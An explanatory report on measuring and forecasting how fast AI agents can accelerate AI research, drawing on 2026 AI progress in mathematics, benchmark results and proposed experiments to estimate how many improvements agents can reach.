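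AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a mild case. It made a kernel 23 percent faster, but this cut training time by only about 1 percent. That implies the kernel had taken up roughly 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much.

The spurt is even shorter if the second process has a low ceiling. For example, if that process is chip code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, A₂ can't go above 2, and AI can add at most the 1.33x in the second row.

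Not every pair of processes works like this. In Patel and Han's experiment, the gains from better data and better training recipes multiplied. If that held without limit, AI could keep raising overall efficiency by improving the data alone. Stalls are more likely between steps that use compute one after another, such as the kernels in a training run.

Cunningham and colleagues hold the first process fixed to isolate the effect of AI. A real company would move its researchers to whatever AI couldn't improve, and the next generation of AI might be able to help there too. Progress would then come in spurts, and the length of each pause would depend on how top-heavy the neglected process is.

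### Fast progress on what is easy to test

Uneven progress could also affect what the resulting AI systems are good at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ability feeds back into AI research. An acceleration could therefore produce large advances in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while progress in messier work stayed slow, for example because it needed data that nobody had collected.

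The results for individual skills in *TrainExplorer* show something like this on a small scale. These are the scores of the Qwen3-4B model after GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained it, next to those of its developer's own version:

| Skill | Trained by the agent | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Science questions | 30.5 | 33.3 |
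| School mathematics | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |

Being easy to test evidently isn't enough to make a skill easy to teach in ten hours. The agent beat the developer at calling functions, where a program can check the answer, but got little more than half the developer's score in competition mathematics, which is also easy to check. It did by far the worst at creative writing, which is a matter of taste.

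METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled mostly concerns well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. He adds that the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the case against a lasting gap between narrow and broad abilities. An agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover a much better way of learning, such as an algorithm that needs very few examples and keeps updating the model's weights while people use it. This would help with almost everything, including skills the benchmark never tested. The Transformer is a precedent, since its inventors developed it mainly for translation.

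A discovery like that would probably be very high on the tree. Agents failed to match a much smaller advance, the training method in Owen and Bye's test. But an agent could find a general learning method without aiming for one. The amount of training data a model needs is easy to measure, and reducing it was one of the goals in *Auto-Research Arena*. A method that learned from very few examples would have scored far better on that goal than anything the agents found.

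## What does AI's recent progress in mathematics show about apparently hard problems?

Mathematics is a good test of the prediction that agents solve the easy problems, then stall until a better model arrives. Its open problems are public, many are decades old, and a computer can check a proof.

In a March 2026 interview with Patel, Terence Tao described much the same pattern in the Erdős problems, a list of more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Mathematicians had solved about fifty of them with help from AI, and about six hundred remained unsolved. For about a month, AI models had solved some problems on their own in a single attempt. These solutions then stopped, although Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the list. He thought the next big advance in models might bring "a few more" solutions.

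Hardly anyone had worked on most of the fifty problems. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and there was almost no literature on them. A typical AI solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. Tao said that in systematic studies, an AI tool solved any given problem only 1 or 2 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his earlier estimate that 1 to 2 percent of open problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal human help. In apple-picking terms, that earlier figure estimates the share of apples within reach, and it makes mathematics look extremely top-heavy.

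A problem can be counted as solved when someone finds an old solution, so the tally of solved problems should be read with some care. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to add about 100 Erdős problems to the tally since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. At one point in 2026, the Rényi Institute in Budapest counted 488 of 1,179 problems as solved. In August, 652 were still open.

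### From May to November

After a short pause, OpenAI announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. This problem was famous, and the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it. Within days, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems, so one hard discovery had made easier ones possible.

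Larger results followed. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. According to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6, then withdrew three of the papers and revised 14 within a day.

The best-known result was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found a proof with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed several independent checkers the next day. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, which grew to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem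 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

Few people expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what agents can do alone for two reasons. First, Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier version of the setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude's key contribution came near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Second, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months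 earlier. If his proof holds up, humans could have solved the problem without AI in the same year.

Nobody knows yet whether Alpöge and Claude found the proof through a deep new idea or through an enormous amount of known technique. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. But Williams reports that this proof is so long and rough that it is impossible to say whether its ideas will help elsewhere.

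### Was there a jump with each generation?

The events of 2026 fit part of the prediction. There was a burst of easy solutions, then a pause, then harder solutions from newer models. But no pause has been visible since May. Cunningham and Shetty expected frequent model releases to hide the pauses, so the lack of visible ones is only weak evidence against their model.

It is also hard to tell how much of each jump came from greater ability. In August, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had made ten advances in mathematics. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a roundup of reactions, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that the older models Sol and Fable could then prove one of the same results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in an ordinary chat. That solution had apparently been within the older models' reach, but nobody had pointed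 them at the problem. (It helps to know that a problem can be solved, even without a hint about how.)

### Successes without failures

All of these results are successes that someone chose to announce. OpenAI released solutions to 372 problems, but its success rate would be far higher if its models had tried 400 problems than if they had tried 20,000. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described the record in spring as "scattered successes" among many unreported failures. The published accounts also rarely show what the failed attempts cost or how much people helped.

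*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this problem by fixing the list in advance. Thomas Bloom runs the website that tracks the Erdős problems. When he started it in 2023, he wondered whether modern techniques might solve the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). For the benchmark, he chose the 68 conjectures he considered the hardest and most interesting of the 652 open problems. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the proof in Lean.

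GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, two older ones from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. These are its results over all attempts:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74, on colouring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
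| Problem 1, on sets with distinct sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548, on trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571, on networks that avoid a pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others that it tried at least twice | 0 of 172 | None |

This looks a lot like an agent with a fixed reach. The model solved two problems every time and most of the others never. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, its 14 successes would probably have been spread over about 14 problems. Extra money helped only a little. The whole effort cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the first run, and raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five.

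The limit didn't last. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. A quarter of the hardest problems on the list had been solved in under three months, although the other 51 were still open. Bloom had picked the problems beforehand, so reporting bias can't explain this. But the count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help.

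The low scores in the first run may also have made the problems look harder for AI than they were. A model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean, especially if it must first prove standard results that Lean's library lacks. OpenAI may also have spent far more than $300 on each problem. So some of the increase from two to 17 probably reflects larger budgets rather than greater ability.

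Even so, Tao's winter estimate of 1 to 2 percent was out of date by autumn, though it may well have been accurate when he made it. Many problems in mathematics seem to have been only slightly too hard for the agents at the time.

### Why human difficulty was a poor guide

AI solved the problems on Bloom's list before many less celebrated ones. If it found the same problems hard as people do, those on the list should have been among the last it solved. Even if every problem in OpenAI's release had come from his website, about 280 of the 652 would still be open, most of them less celebrated than the 17 on the list. One reason is that AI companies aim at famous problems, so the less famous ones may be open only because no one has tried them.

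Some problems may also have seemed hard because people spent decades trying to prove something false. The unit distance conjecture turned out to be false, and so did Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction. In Problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that colouring a network so that linked points differ could take infinitely many colours, even if removing very few links would make any finite part of it two-colourable. The model proved that three colours are enough when few enough links have to be removed, with an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call elementary. In July,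 Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. A searcher who doesn't share the experts' expectations might find such problems easier than the experts do.

AI also has an advantage in breadth. In late 2025, mathematicians including Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from many fields. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the group, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but the group took a day or two, even though they weren't experts in many of the fields. A problem that needs techniques from two distant fields is hard for people because few of them know both, but it may not be especially hard for a model that has read the literature of both.

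This should make us less confident in judgements about which AI research ideas are deep. METR's ratings of the speedrun records, for example, describe how ideas look to a person. Agents failed to match a recent training method in Owen and Bye's test, but that snapshot of their abilities could go out of date as quickly as Tao's.

### From theorems to better AI

An AI system can be useful in mathematics even if most of its attempts fail. If it solves one problem in a hundred and writes its proofs in Lean, a computer can reject the other ninety-nine attempts for very little money. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows logically from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. No similar check exists for a new way of pre-training a language model, which can look right on paper and then fail in an expensive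 experiment. AI's rapid progress in mathematics is therefore most informative about the parts of AI research that are quick to test.

Ability in mathematics doesn't fully carry over even to programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Williams thinks proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles some of the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, but he takes seriously the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't generalise far beyond mathematics and code.

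The famous problems had also already been stated precisely. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they decide which experiments are worth running.

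Most importantly, a theorem doesn't by itself make the next model better. In the dynamic apple-picking model, each improvement found adds to the reach of the next generation, but for theorems this height gain is close to zero. AI companies made their models better at mathematics by other means, so the 2026 results show how fast reach can rise, but they don't show that agents' own discoveries were raising it. Proofs might contribute indirectly, since a company can train its next model on computer-checked solutions.

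## Which measurements could reveal the shape of a field?

An agent's results show how many improvements it can reach in a field, but calculating the reachable share also requires the total number left. Suppose an agent can reach 20 improvements in each of two fields, one with 25 left and the other with 100. Its progress looks the same in both and levels off at the same point, although it can reach 80 percent of the improvements in the first field and only 20 percent in the second. To tell the fields apart, researchers also have to estimate how many improvements the agent can't find.

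### Why agents level off

Even the number of improvements within reach is hard to observe, because agents' progress also levels off when their setup is poor or their tests are noisy. Suppose training time varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 percent. An agent then has to run the old and new recipes eight times each to distinguish a 1 percent gain from chance at about two standard errors, and 200 times each for a 0.2 percent gain. An agent that uses a fixed number of runs for each test will therefore appear to hit a ceiling once the remaining gains are small.

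Researchers can check whether an agent's tests are limiting it by adding known improvements to its list of candidate changes and seeing whether it discards them. They can also describe an idea to the agent. If the agent then makes the idea work, it was short of ideas, but if it still fails, it probably lacks the skill to carry the idea out.

### A scale for height

The shape of a field also depends on how we measure height. Imagine ten improvements that would take a skilled person 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 hours to find. Here they are on three scales:

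| Scale | Improvements in the lower half | Improvements in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours, from 0 to 512 | 9 | 1 |
| Doublings of human hours, from 0 to 9 | 5 | 5 |
| An agent's chance of failure, from 0 to 100% | 3 | 7 |

The last row assumes an agent that finds a four-hour improvement half the time and whose odds of success halve each time the hours double. The same ten improvements look bottom-heavy on the first scale, evenly spread on the second, and top-heavy on the third.

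The reachable share doesn't depend on the scale used to measure ability. An agent that can find the six easiest improvements has a share of 60 percent on every scale. But the density depends on what counts as a small step in ability, so a claim about density needs a stated scale.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. He thinks that without such a scale, we can't say whether AI is improving exponentially or whether a new model is a big leap.

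Researchers can still choose a scale for a particular purpose. Human hours are easy to understand but can be a poor guide to what agents find hard, as the window_size bug showed. A company can use money to add up salaries, model calls and experiments, but the dollar cost of finding an improvement can fall when chips get cheaper, even if no agent gets better. Researchers can also score each improvement by the ability of the weakest model that can find it. This scale comes closest to height in the apple-picking model, but it can't rank improvements that no model has found.

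Researchers can ask whether algorithmic efficiency will accelerate without agreeing on a scale for ability. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the effect of ability on research by the effect of efficiency on ability. Stretching the ability scale makes one of these effects larger and the other smaller, but their product stays the same. Researchers do need a scale to say whether ability itself will accelerate.

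### Several generations of models on one problem

The most direct way to estimate the density is to give successive models the same starting code, budget and software, and count what each one adds over the one before. These additions should shrink with each model in a bottom-heavy field and grow in a top-heavy one.

The comparison should space the models by ability, not by release date. Suppose that each point on an ability index brings one more improvement within reach, and that three successive models score 140, 142 and 150. The second model could then make two more improvements than the first, and the third could make eight more than the second. Plotting these gains by generation would make the field look top-heavy, although its improvements are evenly spread.

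Each run also has to continue until it levels off, so that a faster search doesn't look like a longer reach.

Memory is harder to rule out. In some of METR's runs starting from the 12th speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying known speedrun improvements, and it could name later records when METR asked. Newer models usually have more recent training data, which may contain more of the answers. Gains would then grow from one model generation to the next, as they would in a top-heavy field. A developer may also have trained its models on the test problem. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on the speedrun.

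A problem whose history is private would be safer. Companies have many such problems in their own code, though they would have to keep that code out of the training data.

### Starting points with different histories

Starting the same agent at several points in a problem's history could show whether people take the easy improvements first. Cunningham and Shetty assume that people don't.

Suppose that a field has 100 improvements, 80 of them easy enough for an agent to find. An agent that starts before people have found any can find all 80. If people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate, one unit of human spending leaves 29 of the 80 for the agent. If they find the easy ones three times as fast as the hard ones, it leaves only four. Even a rough experiment could detect this difference.

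The best test of the apple-picking model against the Jones model would compare how much progress an agent makes after earlier human work and after earlier agent work. A company could have people improve one copy of a program and agents improve another until both are equally efficient, then start a fresh run of the same agent on each. Only the apple-picking model predicts that the fresh run will make less progress on the copy that agents had already improved. In a top-heavy field, the agents may never make their copy as efficient as the people's, which would also be informative.

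The experiment also needs a human team on each copy. In the apple-picking model, people should do equally well on both. If they also struggle with the copy that agents improved, the agents may have left code that is hard to work with.

Public problems are becoming less suitable for such comparisons. METR wants a starting point old enough to contain little agent work but recent enough that models haven't learned what came next. As more contributors use AI, fewer points in a problem's history will meet both conditions.

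### Larger budgets and repeated runs

Giving an agent a larger budget helps show whether it has reached a real ceiling or is just searching slowly. An agent that has found 95 percent of the improvements within its reach can find only a few more, however much it spends. In the static model, an agent that has found 30 percent would more than triple its total if it spent ten times as much.

Some of the extra money should go to fresh runs, because a single long run can get stuck. The overlap between runs also gives an estimate of how many improvements they have all missed. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

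Suppose an agent runs twice from the same code and finds 20 improvements the first time and 15 the second, with 10 in common. The second run found half of the first run's improvements. If it also found half of all the improvements within reach, there are about 30 in total. The two runs together found 25, so about five remain.

The estimate covers only improvements that this agent could find. The overlap would be the same whether there were five more improvements beyond its reach or five thousand.

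The method assumes that every improvement within reach is equally easy to find, as Cunningham and Shetty's static model does. If some are easier to find than others, the estimate is too low. Suppose 50 improvements are within reach, and each run has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the 10 easiest and a 20 percent chance of finding each of the other 40. On average, a run finds 17 improvements and two runs have 9.7 in common, which gives an estimate of 30 instead of 50. Both runs find most of the easy improvements, so the search looks more complete than it is.

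Other mistakes can make the estimate too high, such as counting two versions of the same idea as different improvements, which hides some of the overlap. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. With eight improvements in common the estimate would be 38, and with twelve it would be 25. Several runs would give a steadier estimate than two, especially if each run tends to get stuck in a different place.

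Human discoveries can extend the method to improvements beyond the agents' reach. Suppose people start from the same code and find 20 improvements, five of which are among the agents' 25. The agents have found five sixths of what they can reach, so about six of the people's 20 are probably within the agents' reach. This implies that the agents can reach about 30 percent of the field, and that the whole field contains about 100 improvements. If the agents could reach 50 improvements rather than 30, the same counts would imply a share of 50 percent.

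This comparison works only if the human discoveries are a fair sample of the field. The estimated share will be too high if people mostly find easy improvements, and probably too low if researchers test agents only on discoveries good enough to publish. The agents also must not have seen the human solutions. Even so, this comparison comes closer than any other to measuring the reachable share directly.

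### Human and agent progress in the same currency

Researchers could also estimate the size of a field from how quickly human returns diminish. Suppose that people find 10 improvements with their first $100,000 and eight with their second. If each further $100,000 yields four fifths as many as the last, they will eventually find 50 in total. An agent that levels off at 24 improvements can therefore reach 48 percent of the field.

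Small changes in the counts greatly change the result. If the second $100,000 had found nine improvements instead of eight, the estimated total would be 100 and the reachable share would be 24 percent. In the speedrun, human effort per gain barely changed for more than a year, so there was no decline to estimate the total from.

Even without a total, comparing costs helps a company decide whom or what to pay. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see the returns to spending on agents, on people and on the two together, for real problems in training language models. The budgets need to include experiments as well as salaries and model calls, or agents that run thousands of experiments will look too cheap.

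Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose randomised trials with the same three groups in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They warn that skilled participants are expensive and that results depend on participants' skill. Trends are also hard to follow because different people will take part in each round. Agents are easier to compare over time because researchers can rerun an old model while it remains available.

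### What only AI companies can count

AI companies know far more than outsiders about where their improvements come from. Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to publish three things: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and inference, and how much AI contributes to research, such as its share of technical advances. They found no public data on what companies spend on inference for research.

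Spending matters because the number of discoveries can grow while returns fall. If agents make twice as many improvements as last year but cost ten times as much to run, each dollar buys a fifth as many improvements. A company that published only the number of improvements would make returns appear to be rising.

To learn about the shape of a field, a company would need to record every attempt, including the failures: who or what suggested the idea, who tried to make it work, what resources it took and how much it helped. A list of successes alone can mostly reflect what the company asked its agents to try. Suppose agents tried 900 adjustments and 20 new methods, and 90 of the adjustments and 10 of the new methods succeeded. The successes alone would make the field look bottom-heavy, even though only 10 percent of the adjustments worked, compared with half of the new methods.

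Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and what the effects are. Several use records that companies already keep, such as the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Another tracks how companies divide their compute. If a growing share went to running AI models internally rather than for customers, that would suggest more automation and not just a growing business. Software could also track whether researchers spend less time writing code and more time checking what AI has written.

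Like Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of its research, these measures would show how much of the work AI does, not how hard its discoveries are. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of them lag behind events. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, automating that last task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also points out that Anthropic has reported several such measures without proposing a value at which it would limit automation.

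Surveys of researchers are easy to run but unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

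Outside researchers can learn more if a company gives them access to internal data. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR spent 11 weeks examining performance data on released and unreleased models, along with records of compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, this left METR confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It would have been very hard to rule out that explanation using only public data.

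Reviewers with access can still disagree with a company, though. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Companies may also be reluctant to publish a detailed record of which ideas worked, because it would be very useful to a rival. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Counts of successes and failures by level of difficulty would reveal much less, and they might be enough to estimate the field's shape. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that outside groups could help check them.

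### Experiments that vary compute and data

Better records wouldn't solve every problem with historical data. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued for experiments because existing estimates of the return to research rely on poor measures of effort. A count of papers about language, for example, leaves out the computer vision research behind residual connections, which the Transformer uses.

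Ho and Whitfill proposed testing how much of AI progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han later did on a small scale. They also suggested giving researchers random compute budgets to see how much their discoveries depend on compute, and checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The last experiment would show whether agents can find important improvements with tests that use little compute. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a full answer requires training at the largest scale, which few organisations can afford.

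Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, a company could ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Small differences in managers' answers would matter a lot. In the formula Davidson used, doubling labour alone speeds up research by 33 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by 41 percent if it is 1. Only the first case limits how fast research can go, but managers are unlikely to guess accurately enough to tell the two apart.

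Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an experiment with AI labour, which could vary the amount of labour much more. With 100 times the labour, research would go 2 times and 10 times as fast under the same two elasticities. But if the extra agents run out of improvements within their reach, progress will also level off, and compute will look like more of a bottleneck than it is. Researchers could check for this by giving stalled agents more compute. If the agents still make no progress, compute wasn't what held them back.

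### Before and after full automation

Experiments on agents that can't yet do all of AI research could be falsely reassuring, as the forum post about the apple-picking model objected. The post still recommends that companies prepare the experiments now, so that they can repeat them with little effort when researchers have less time to design new ones.

The objection is strong for experiments that measure how far today's agents get, but weaker for experiments about training. If an algorithm's advantage disappears at large scale, it will disappear no matter who discovered the algorithm. Experiments on several generations of agents can also show whether the returns are changing, although a trend can break when AI takes over the last human task.

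The expenditure horizon exists only while people overtake agents at some budget, so it can't be measured once agents do better at every budget. For that stage, METR suggests measuring what each percentage gain costs when agents do the work, as it did for people in the speedrun.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises models in which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. It argues that forecasts also need to consider how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort in parallel.

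A company could begin to measure this by giving the same problem to 100 copies of an agent for one day and to 10 copies for ten days. Both groups would do the same total work. If the smaller group found much more, the larger one probably lost time because some experiments had to wait for the results of others, or because its agents duplicated one another's work. If both groups stopped at the same improvements, the limit would more likely be reach.
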